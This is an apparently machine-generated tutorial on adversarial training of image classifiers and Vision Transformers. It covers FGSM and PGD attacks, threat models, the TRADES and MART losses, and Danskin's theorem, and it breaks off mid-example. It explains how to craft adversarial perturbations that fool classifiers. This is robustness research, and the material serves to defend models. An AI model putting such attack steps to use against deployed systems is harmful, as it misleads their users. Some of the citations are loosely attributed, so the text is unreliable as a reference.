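# Adversarial Training with Projected Gradient Descent for Vision Models and Vision Transformers

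## Adversarial examples and Vision Transformers

Adversarial training is a method for reducing the errors a machine learning model makes on deliberately altered inputs. During training, an algorithm alters each input, within a small fixed limit, to increase the model's error, and the model learns from the altered version. For image classifiers, this algorithm is usually projected gradient descent (PGD), which makes the alteration in several small steps. Researchers first developed the method on convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the standard image models of the 2010s, and later applied it to Vision Transformers (ViTs), a design from 2020 that cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence.

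An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a model misclassify it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a panda picture. The network labels the original correctly but mislabels the altered copy, though the two would look the same to a person.

### Discovery in deep networks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name and a way of finding them in deep networks. They treated the search as an optimisation problem. Take an image x with m pixel values, each on a scale from 0 to 1, a classifier f, and a wrong label l. The task is to find the smallest change r that makes the classifier output l:

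$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

Here ‖r‖₂ is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change, and the second condition keeps the result a valid image. An exact solution is hard to compute for a deep network, so they approximated it. They ran a standard optimiser, L-BFGS, on a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss for the label l. (The loss is the number that training drives down. It is high when the network gives a label a low probability.)

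The search succeeded on every sample they tried, in every network they studied. One of these was AlexNet, a CNN for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. AlexNet classified every photograph in one altered set as an ostrich. The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

Random noise of that size does almost nothing, because the direction of the change matters far more than its size. In the same paper, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the images in MNIST, a dataset of small handwritten digits, hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large brought accuracy to zero.

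Some adversarial examples also worked on networks other than the one they came from. Szegedy and colleagues computed examples against a small MNIST network and tested them on a separately trained network with half as many units per layer. The second network misclassified 20.3% of them, compared with 0% of images with a somewhat larger amount of Gaussian noise. In the reverse direction, the rate was only 6.6%.

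### The fast gradient sign method

A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

L is the loss, θ stands for the model's weights and y is the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss would change if that value rose. The sign function keeps only the sign of each rate, so every pixel value moves by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss. Ordinary training also computes gradients by backpropagation, but uses them to change the weights while the image stays fixed.

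Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its input values, to explain why one small step can be enough to create an adversarial example. If there are n input values and the weights have average magnitude m, moving every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by ε·m·n. The shift therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though each value changes by only ε.

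A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values (three per pixel). Suppose every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 4/255. The change to each value then contributes less than 0.0002, but the contributions all have the same sign and add up to about 24. With random signs, they would mostly cancel, leaving a sum of around 0.06.

The attack also worked on real networks. At ε = 0.007, roughly the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can record, it changed the label that GoogLeNet, a CNN, gave to an ImageNet photograph. On MNIST at ε = 0.25, a network with no convolutions misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Although this ε is much larger, people can still read the altered digits easily because the originals are nearly pure black and white. Training on random noise of the same size gave little protection. A network trained on images with ±ε added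 at random to each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples.

The strict form of the linear account has not held up. If a network behaved linearly around an input, an image and its adversarial copy would lie in the same linear region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie in different regions, with significantly more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along a random one. FGSM can still succeed because the loss only has to be higher at the end of the step than at the start. But where the loss surface curves, a single step may miss the point of highest loss within the allowed perturbation, which is one reason to take several shorter steps, as PGD does.

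### What an attacker may know and change

Any measurement of robustness depends on a threat model, which specifies what an attacker may change and what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, and can compute its gradients. FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to gradients and uses only the model's outputs on chosen inputs.

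A transfer attack is a black-box attack that exploits the overlap between models that Szegedy and colleagues noticed. The attacker computes adversarial examples on a source model and submits them to the target. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes such an attacker as one who may know the rough architecture and the training data but cannot access the network itself. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) points out that transfer attacks can also be used to check for gradient masking, in which a model's gradients mislead white-box attacks although adversarial examples still exist.

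The other half of the threat model is the perturbation budget ε, the maximum allowed norm, or size, of δ, the list of changes to the pixel values. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change, max|δᵢ|, so an ℓ∞ limit lets the attacker change every value by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(Σδᵢ²), and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, Σ|δᵢ|. An ℓ2 or ℓ1 limit lets the attacker choose between large changes to a few values and small changes to all of them.

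Most of the research uses an ℓ∞ limit and a few datasets. CIFAR-10, created by Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes, all in colour and 32 by 32 pixels. ImageNet-1K, often just called "ImageNet", has about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes, and models usually process them at 224 by 224 pixels. Imagenette is a subset of ten ImageNet classes that are easy to tell apart, such as tench, church and garbage truck, so experiments on it take little compute.

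*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020), a public leaderboard for robust models, set the ℓ∞ budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. An 8-bit image stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255. With a budget of 8/255, each of these values can change by up to 8, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. At 4/255 the range is 116 to 124, or about 1.6% of the full scale in either direction.

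The leaderboard's ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. An attacker could use it all to change one value by half the full scale, or spread it evenly over the image's 3,072 values and change each by a little over 2/255. An ℓ∞ attack that changes every value by the full 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, so a perturbation that looks small under one norm can be large under another.

Croce and colleagues use perturbation budgets small enough that an image's true label should stay the same. They call robustness to these perturbations necessary but not sufficient, because a real-world attacker could rotate or recolour an image, and neither change stays within a small ℓ∞ limit.

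### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under attack. Strictly, an image counts toward robust accuracy only if no permitted change can make the model misclassify it. Checking this exactly is intractable in general, and for norm limits like these it is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack could find adversarial examples that this one missed.

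Final measurements usually use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different loss functions. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box method. Each attack runs only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks.

A large CNN that led the CIFAR-10 leaderboard in 2021 had a clean accuracy of 92.23%. Its robust accuracy was 66.58% under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 8/255, and one further attack lowered this to 66.56%. This small drop suggests, but does not prove, that the AutoAttack result was a fairly tight upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy.

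Attacks take a lot of computation, so researchers often run them on a sample. Shao and colleagues measured clean accuracy on the full ImageNet test set but robust accuracy on 1,000 images, where a figure near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. RobustBench's ImageNet sample has 5,000 images, which lowers the standard error to about 0.7 points. Differences in dataset, budget or attack can shift robust accuracy by much more than that, so two figures are comparable only when all three match.

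### How a Vision Transformer classifies an image

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, built the ViT by changing the Transformer, a network designed for text, as little as they could. The ViT receives a sequence of image patches instead of a sequence of words. The mid-sized version, ViT-B/16 ("B" for Base, 16 for the patch width), processes a 224 by 224 colour image as follows.

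The model first cuts the image into a 14 by 14 grid of patches, 196 in total. Each patch is 16 by 16 pixels with three color channels, so it holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The same linear map turns each patch into a vector of 768 numbers, called a token. The model puts one extra token, the class token, at the front, for a total of 197. The class token's starting value is learned and does not depend on the image.

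The later layers do not depend on the order of the tokens, so the model adds a learned vector, called a position embedding, to each token to mark its position. At the start of training, these vectors carry no information about which patches are neighbours.

The 197 tokens then pass through 12 identical-looking blocks, each with its own weights. The first half of a block is self-attention, which mixes information between tokens. From each token the model computes a query, a key and a value, all by linear maps. It compares every query with every key by an inner product, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and replaces each token's content with the weighted average of all the values:

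$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a query. ViT-B computes attention 12 times in parallel with different maps ("heads"), with d = 64 in each, and combines the results. The second half of the block is a small two-layer network, the MLP, which processes each token separately, widening it from 768 numbers to 3,072 and then narrowing it back to 768. Each half normalises its input before processing it, then adds its output to the original input.

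After the last block, the model keeps only the class token. A final layer maps that vector to one score per class (1,000 for ImageNet-1K), and the highest score is the prediction. Every operation from the pixels to the scores is differentiable, so an attacker can compute ∇ₓL and apply FGSM to a ViT exactly as to a CNN.

A CNN's basic operation is a small filter, often 3 by 3, that slides across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. One such layer combines only immediate neighbours, and a second extends the reach to 5 by 5 pixels. The network combines information from distant parts of the image only after many layers, or after it has shrunk the image. In a ViT, by contrast, a change to one patch can affect all 197 tokens in the first block. Experiments are needed to determine whether this makes an ordinary ViT easier or harder to attack.

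The sliding filter also builds in two assumptions that suit photographs: nearby pixels are related, and a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A ViT has to learn most of this from data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that ViTs trained on ImageNet alone, without strong regularisation, scored a few percentage points below ResNets (a common family of CNNs) of similar size. When pre-trained on 14 million to 300 million images, ViTs matched or beat the best CNNs.

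### Variants

Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020), in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, removed much of that need for data. Their DeiT-B has the same architecture as ViT-B but is trained only on ImageNet-1K, and its training relies on heavy augmentation (strong random changes to the training images). It reaches 81.8% clean accuracy at 224 by 224 pixels. DeiT-S has 22 million parameters, compared with DeiT-B's 86 million, and is a common choice when compute is limited.

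*Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduces Swin, which starts with smaller patches of 4 by 4 pixels and restricts attention to local windows of 7 by 7 patches. The windows shift from one layer to the next so that information can pass between them. Deeper layers merge neighbouring patches, much as a CNN reduces the resolution of its feature maps.

XCiT (El-Nouby, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) computes attention between the features inside tokens rather than between tokens, so its computation grows linearly rather than quadratically with the number of patches. Small 3 by 3 convolutions pass information between neighbouring patches. XCiT also uses a convolutional stem in place of the original ViT's patch stem, the single linear map described above. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, 2022) describes how the stem's four convolution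 layers each halve the image's width, from 224 to 112, 56, 28 and 14, which produces the same 14 by 14 grid.

ConvNeXt is a CNN with no attention. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, built it by altering a ResNet step by step to resemble Swin, with a patch stem of 4 by 4 pixels and larger 7 by 7 filters. Before changing the architecture, they retrained the ordinary ResNet-50 with a recipe close to those of DeiT and Swin, which raised its clean accuracy on ImageNet from 76.1% to 78.8%. The small Swin model they wanted to match reached 81.3%, so about half of the apparent gap between the two architectures came from the training recipe.

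## How PGD adversarial training works

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a single optimisation problem with one part nested inside the other:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its correct label and δ the perturbation. S is the set of perturbations that the threat model allows, such as those within an ℓ∞ budget of ε. 𝔼 is the average over the data distribution D, which training approximates by the average over the training set. Min-max problems of this kind go back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s.

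The inner maximisation is the attack, which keeps the weights θ fixed and searches for the allowed perturbation with the highest loss. The outer minimisation is the training, which changes the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. If ε is zero, no perturbation is allowed and the problem becomes ordinary training.

The maximum is inside the minimum, so the attacker moves after the weights are chosen. *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a chapter of an online tutorial, explains that the attacker is assumed to know the weights and can tailor the attack to them. The formula therefore describes a white-box threat model.

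Solving the inner problem exactly could guarantee robustness. The loss is usually the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct label. If the highest loss within the budget is below log 2, or about 0.69, the correct label has a probability above one half at every allowed point, so no allowed perturbation can change the prediction. But exact maximisation is intractable for deep networks, and PGD may miss the highest loss, so a low loss under PGD is evidence of robustness but does not prove it.

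### The PGD attack

PGD starts at a random point near the image and then repeats one update k times:

$$x^{(0)} = x + u, \qquad u_i \sim \text{Uniform}(-\varepsilon,\varepsilon)$$

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The number of steps often appears in the name, so PGD-7 is PGD with seven steps. The method is called "descent" even though the attack increases the loss, because gradient ascent on the loss is the same as gradient descent on its negative.

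The random start u shifts each pixel value by its own random amount within the budget. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes PGD by this start from the basic iterative method, an earlier attack that repeats small FGSM steps from the original image. Without it, every attack during training would start at the original image, and the network could learn a form of gradient masking in which the loss surface is nearly flat at that point and steep a short distance away.

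PGD recomputes the gradient ∇ₓL at each new point, which requires a forward pass through the network to get the loss and a backward pass to get the gradient. FGSM computes the gradient only once, at the original image, and uses it for the whole perturbation.

The step size α is how far each pixel value moves in one step. It has to be large enough for k steps to reach the edge of the budget, but small enough for the attack to respond when the gradient changes direction.

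The projection Π returns any point outside the budget to the nearest allowed point. Under an ℓ∞ limit, it clips each value separately to the range from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε. For example, if a pixel starts at 120 and the budget is 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, the highest allowed value is 128. If the attack has raised the pixel to 127, a further step of 2 would take it to 129, and the projection sets it back to 128. Implementations usually also clip the result to the valid range for an image. Under an ℓ2 limit, the projection instead shortens the whole perturbation to length ε if it is longer.

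### Why the step uses the sign of the gradient

Close to the current point, the loss is almost linear. If g is the gradient and d is a small step, then

$$L(x+d) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i d_i$$

Suppose no entry of d may exceed α in size. The limit applies to each entry separately, so we can maximise each term of the sum on its own. The largest value of gᵢdᵢ is α|gᵢ|, which the step reaches when dᵢ has size α and the same sign as gᵢ. The best step is therefore α·sign(g), and the predicted gain is α times the sum of the absolute gradient values, or α‖g‖₁. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024) states the same result for α = 1.

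For example, if the gradient is (1, 0.5) and each coordinate can change by at most 1, the sign step (1, 1) has a predicted gain of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. A step along the gradient, (1, 0.5), stays within the same limit but has a predicted gain of only 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, because it uses half of the allowed change in the second coordinate.

The steepest step depends on the norm used to limit it. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) gives the steepest steps for ℓ2 and ℓ1 limits. Under an ℓ2 limit, the step is the gradient scaled to the allowed length. Under an ℓ1 limit, the step changes only the pixel value with the largest gradient.

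The sign step is optimal only for the linear approximation of the loss. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that, for a smooth loss, a sign step of size ε reaches the true maximum to within an error of order ε². Halving the step therefore cuts this error to about a quarter.

One drawback of taking the sign, noted in *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023), is that it discards the size of each gradient value, so a pixel that barely affects the loss moves as far as one that affects it strongly. Attacks under an ℓ∞ limit mostly use the sign anyway. Mądry and colleagues said they used it because it makes the step size simpler to set. Every step moves each pixel value by α, however large or small an image's gradients are.

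### A worked example

An example with two coordinates, a and b, shows how FGSM and PGD differ. Let both coordinates lie between −1 and 1, and let the loss be

$$L(a,b) = a - a^2 + 0.5\,b$$

The gradient is (1 − 2a, 0.5). Both attacks start at the centre of the box, (0, 0), where the loss is 0. PGD normally starts at a random point, but using the same starting point for both attacks makes the comparison easier to follow.

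At the centre the gradient is (1, 0.5). Both components are positive, so FGSM with a step of 1 moves to the corner (1, 1), where the loss is 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. Under the linear approximation, the gain would be 1.5. The actual gain is much smaller because the loss rises with a only until a = 0.5 and then falls.

PGD with a step of 0.25 computes the gradient again after each move:

| Step | Point (a, b) | Gradient at that point | Loss |
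|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | (1, 0.5) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.3125 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.75) | (0, 0.5) | 0.625 |
| 4 | (0.5, 1) | (0, 0.5) | 0.75 |
| 5 | (0.5, 1.25), clipped to (0.5, 1) | (0, 0.5) | 0.75 |

After two steps, PGD has the same loss as FGSM. The gradient for a is now exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, so a stays at 0.5 while b continues to rise. The fourth step reaches (0.5, 1), which has the highest loss in the box. In the fifth step, b would move to 1.25, outside the box, but the projection returns it to 1, and further steps leave the point unchanged.

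The step of 0.25 happens to land exactly on the peak. With a step of 0.3, a would go from 0 to 0.3 and then to 0.6, where its gradient is negative, so it would then alternate between 0.3 and 0.6. The loss would end up at 0.71 or 0.74, slightly below the maximum. PGD on a real network can overshoot in the same way. A smaller step reduces the overshoot but takes more iterations to cross the box.

This loss surface also has only one peak, but a network's loss can have many, and PGD may climb a lower one. Different random starts can lead to different peaks, so evaluations often run the attack several times on each image and keep the result that is worst for the model.

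### The training loop

For one batch of images, PGD adversarial training works as follows:

1. Take a batch of m training images and their labels, with any ordinary augmentation such as random crops and flips.
2. Draw a random starting perturbation within the budget for each image.
3. Keep the weights fixed and run k steps of PGD on every image, which gives the perturbations δ₁ to δₘ.
4. Keep the perturbations fixed and compute the gradient of the average loss with respect to the weights.
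5. Update the weights with that gradient, discard the perturbations and go on to the next batch.

With a learning rate η, the update in the last step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_\theta L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

This is the usual update of stochastic gradient descent, with xᵢ + δᵢ in place of xᵢ. The update does not differentiate through the attack. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut when the inner maximum is exact and the loss is smooth enough. The labels stay the same because the method assumes that a perturbation within the budget never changes what the image shows.

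The tutorial chapter runs this loop on MNIST with a small CNN, ε = 0.1 on a 0 to 1 scale, and 20 attack steps of size 0.01. After ten passes through the training data, an ordinarily trained copy of the network had 98.9% clean accuracy but 29.2% robust accuracy under the same attack. The adversarially trained copy reached 99.2% clean and 97.2% robust accuracy. According to the tutorial, the small gain in clean accuracy is specific to MNIST. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy on harder datasets.

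The attack accounts for most of the computation. Each of its k steps takes a forward and a backward pass through the whole network, and the weight update takes one more of each. Ordinary training uses only the two passes for the update, so adversarial training takes roughly k + 1 times as much computation, or eight times as much for PGD-7.

Shafahi and colleagues measured a slightly smaller ratio. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training of a WideResNet, a ResNet with wider layers, took 780 minutes, while PGD-7 training took 5,418 minutes, about 6.9 times as long. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of the same size with 100 classes, ordinary training took 811 minutes, PGD-2 training 2,053 and PGD-7 training 5,157. Going from two steps to seven raised robust accuracy from 17.1% to 22.8% under a 20-step PGD attack at ℓ∞ 8/255, but lowered clean accuracy from 67.9% to 59.9%. Later methods shorten training, mainly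 by using fewer passes for the attack.

### Why training needs fresh examples

The loop above uses each perturbation for only one batch. When the same image comes up again in the next pass, the attack starts from a new random point and targets the new weights. Descriptions of the method can make it sound like a one-off addition to the dataset. For instance, *Improving Deep Learning Model Robustness Against Adversarial Attack* (Marchetti and Ho, 2022) describes it as retraining a model on a dataset that includes PGD examples.

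A linear model with two inputs shows why this matters. Suppose its score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, a higher score favours the correct label, and the weights are (1, 0.5). The worst perturbation lowers both inputs by ε, which reduces the score by 1.5ε. If training then changes the weights to (1, −0.5), the same perturbation reduces the score by only 0.5ε, because lowering the second input now raises the score. But lowering the first input and raising the second would again reduce the score by 1.5ε. A model trained only on the old perturbation could therefore do well on it and remain just as easy to attack.

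Mądry and colleagues observed a similar gap between networks on CIFAR-10. They attacked a PGD-trained network at ℓ∞ 8/255 with seven-step PGD examples. The network correctly classified 87.3% of clean images and 86.0% of the examples computed against an ordinarily trained version of itself. Its accuracy fell to 64.2% on examples from a separately PGD-trained copy and to 50.0% on examples computed against its own weights. A fixed set of examples from the start of training would therefore soon become easy for the network, while new attacks would still succeed.

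Florian Tramèr and co-authors trained networks on adversarial examples computed against other, similar networks, which improved resistance to transfer attacks. But Mądry and colleagues found that white-box PGD could still reliably produce adversarial examples for networks trained this way.

New examples also do not help much if the attack is too limited. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide ResNet on FGSM examples at ℓ∞ 8/255. It correctly classified 95.1% of FGSM examples and 90.3% of clean images, but 0.0% of seven-step PGD examples. They attributed this to the narrow range of examples that FGSM produces, which the network can learn to recognise without becoming robust. None of these experiments trained on a fixed set of PGD examples, so they support the case for regeneration only indirectly. But a fixed set has both weaknesses, because its examples were generated against old weights and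 cover only a few of the many perturbations that the budget allows.

Ordinary augmentation also changes the images on every pass, but at random. The lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) describe augmentation as replacing the inner maximum in the min-max formula with an average over random transformations. It prepares the network for typical changes, whereas adversarial training prepares it for the worst change the attack can find.

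### The original settings

Mądry and colleagues used these settings for training, all with an ℓ∞ limit and a random start:

| Dataset | Pixel scale | Budget ε | Steps | Step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 to 1 | 0.3 | 40 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 to 255 | 8 | 7 | 2 |

On the 0 to 1 scale, the CIFAR-10 budget is 8/255 and the step is 2/255. In both settings, the steps add up to more than the budget, with a total of 0.4 against a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 14/255 against 8/255 on CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 pixel value that starts at its original level and keeps moving in one direction reaches the limit after four steps. The other three steps let it move back if the gradient changes sign. Mądry and colleagues ran the attack only once per image in each pass, since the next pass would use a new random start.

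The MNIST network, a CNN with two convolutional layers, had a clean accuracy of 98.8% and a robust accuracy of 89.3% at ε = 0.3 under the strongest attack tested, 100-step PGD with 20 restarts. On CIFAR-10, PGD training lowered a wide ResNet's clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3% but raised its robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255 from 3.5% to 45.8%.

Like FGSM, PGD works on ViTs as well as CNNs. In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the same min-max objective and PGD update to train ViT-B and Swin-B on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. They kept the budget of 8/255 and the step size of 2/255 but increased the number of steps to 10.

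### TRADES and MART

The standard loss in PGD training uses only perturbed images, so it has no separate setting for the balance between clean and robust accuracy. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced a variant called TRADES that adds one. They began by splitting the robust error, the share of images that an allowed perturbation can make the model misclassify, into two parts:

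$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

The natural error is the share of clean images that the model misclassifies. The boundary error is the share of clean images that the model classifies correctly but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, where a small change can alter the label. If a model misclassifies 15 of 100 clean images and an attacker can flip another 30, the robust error is 45% and the robust accuracy is 55%.

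TRADES has one term for each part. In the form that implementations commonly use, which *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, restates, the problem is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[L(f_\theta(x),y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. In the second, f(x) is the list of class probabilities for the clean image and f(x + δ) the list for the perturbed one. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two lists are:

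$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_j p_j \log\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

The second term is zero when the model's outputs on the clean and attacked images are identical, so it penalises any change in the output under attack, whether or not the clean prediction was right. Because it does not involve the label, it can also use unlabelled images.

The weight 1/λ sets the balance between the clean loss and the KL term. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the perturbed image. The clean loss is 0.105 and the KL divergence is 0.226. With a weight of 1, the total is 0.33, and about two-thirds of it comes from the KL term. With a weight of 6, the total is 1.46, and the KL term makes up more than nine-tenths. A larger weight thus pushes training towards stable outputs, even if clean accuracy falls somewhat. A network that gave the same output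 for every image would have a KL term of zero, but it could not distinguish the classes.

Zhang and colleagues measured the trade-off with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They trained and tested at ℓ∞ 0.031, almost exactly 8/255, and used 20-step PGD for the test:

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

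Increasing the weight from 0.1 to 1 raised robust accuracy by about 18 points and lowered clean accuracy by about 4 points. Increasing it from 1 to 5 raised robust accuracy by only 6 more points and lowered clean accuracy by another 5. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the same range of weights lowered clean accuracy by just a quarter of a point, probably because the task is easier.

The attack inside TRADES also differs slightly from standard PGD. It maximises the KL divergence between the model's outputs on the clean and perturbed images, instead of the loss for the correct label. At the clean image, the two outputs are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum, its gradient is zero, and an attack that started there would never move. Zhang and colleagues therefore first add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001.

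With a larger network (a WideResNet) and a weight of 6, TRADES reached 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at 0.031. The model from Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3% and 47.0% in the same comparison. The gap may not come entirely from the loss function, because other training choices matter too. In *Fast Is Better Than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained a different network with standard PGD-7 and a modern learning-rate schedule, which reached 50.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under a stronger PGD attack with 50 steps and 10 restarts.

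*Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2020) introduces MART, which trains on standard PGD examples with a modified cross-entropy loss. MART also adds a KL penalty like that of TRADES, but weights it more heavily when the network assigns a low probability to the correct label of the clean image.

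## What theory establishes about adversarial training

Each update in adversarial training treats the perturbation as fixed, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Optimisation theory can show when such an update lowers the worst-case loss. A low training loss must also carry over to new images, and theorists have studied this problem using simplified data and models.

### Danskin's theorem

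For one image x with label y, the worst-case loss is

$$\rho(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

Danskin's theorem, from 1966, gives the slope of a maximum like this one. It requires a closed and bounded set S, which norm limits satisfy, and a loss whose gradient with respect to the weights exists everywhere and varies continuously. The slope of ρ as the weights start to move in a direction h is then

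$$\rho'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta^*\in\mathcal{S}^*(\theta)} h\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\,x+\delta^*,\,y)$$

where S* is the set of all perturbations that reach the maximum. If there is only one, ρ has an ordinary gradient, equal to the gradient of L with that perturbation held fixed. Changing the weights slightly also moves the worst perturbation, but this has no first-order effect on the loss.

*On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack* (Haldar and Song, 2023) confirms that FGSM finds the exact worst perturbation for logistic regression under an ℓ∞ limit. This perturbation is unique if no weight is zero, so the usual adversarial training update follows the true gradient of the worst-case loss.

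Mądry and colleagues derived a corollary of the theorem for deep networks. According to the corollary, if the gradient at a perturbation that reaches the maximum is not zero, a small step against that gradient lowers ρ. This would justify the training loop even when several perturbations tie for the worst.

Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that their networks did not meet the theorem's conditions exactly. A ReLU unit outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, so its slope jumps at zero. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest of a group of values, has similar kinks. They argued that training would almost never land exactly on a kink. A standard ViT largely avoids this problem because it has no max-pooling and its MLP uses a smooth activation function.

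The other gap, which affects ViTs as much as CNNs, is that PGD may stop at a local maximum, while the theorem needs a global one. Mądry and colleagues replied that a local maximum is the global maximum over some smaller set of perturbations, so the theorem still applies to that set. But that set excludes any worse perturbation elsewhere in the budget. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses a version of the theorem that covers non-smooth networks but still needs at least one exact maximiser. The paper includes an example in which a suboptimal perturbation gives a gradient of zero, so training cannot proceed.

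Some convergence proofs allow for an imperfect attack. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) measures how much further the loss could rise within the budget if it were linear around the attack's final point. Training converges if this amount stays below a set tolerance and some further assumptions hold. Other proofs cover very wide networks. The earliest needed smooth activations and a width exponential in the number of input values, while a later one needed only polynomial width for ReLU networks. Both guarantee a small training error only against the attack used in training.

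In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, the loss on PGD examples fell steadily during training on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. This result is weaker evidence about the true worst-case loss.

### The correction to the corollary

*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample to the corollary. When several perturbations maximise the loss, a step against the gradient at one of them can raise the worst-case loss, however small the learning rate.

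The original proof found that ρ rises in the direction of the gradient and inferred that it must fall in the opposite direction. That is true of a smooth function, but at a kink ρ can rise in both directions. *Mathematics of Data* (Cevher, 2023), a lecture by one of Latorre's co-authors, illustrates this with |x|, which is the maximum of xδ over all δ between −1 and 1. At x = 0 every δ reaches the maximum. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, but stepping in the opposite direction, to the left, raises |x|.

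No step could have lowered |x| at that point, because it is already the minimum. The update can also fail when a better direction exists. Suppose a model has two weights, s and t, and two possible perturbations with losses s + 2t and s − 2t, so that

$$\rho(s,t)=\max(s+2t,\;s-2t)$$

At s = t = 0 both losses are zero and both perturbations are maximisers. Their gradients are (1, 2) and (1, −2), with an average of (1, 0). The results of a step of size η are:

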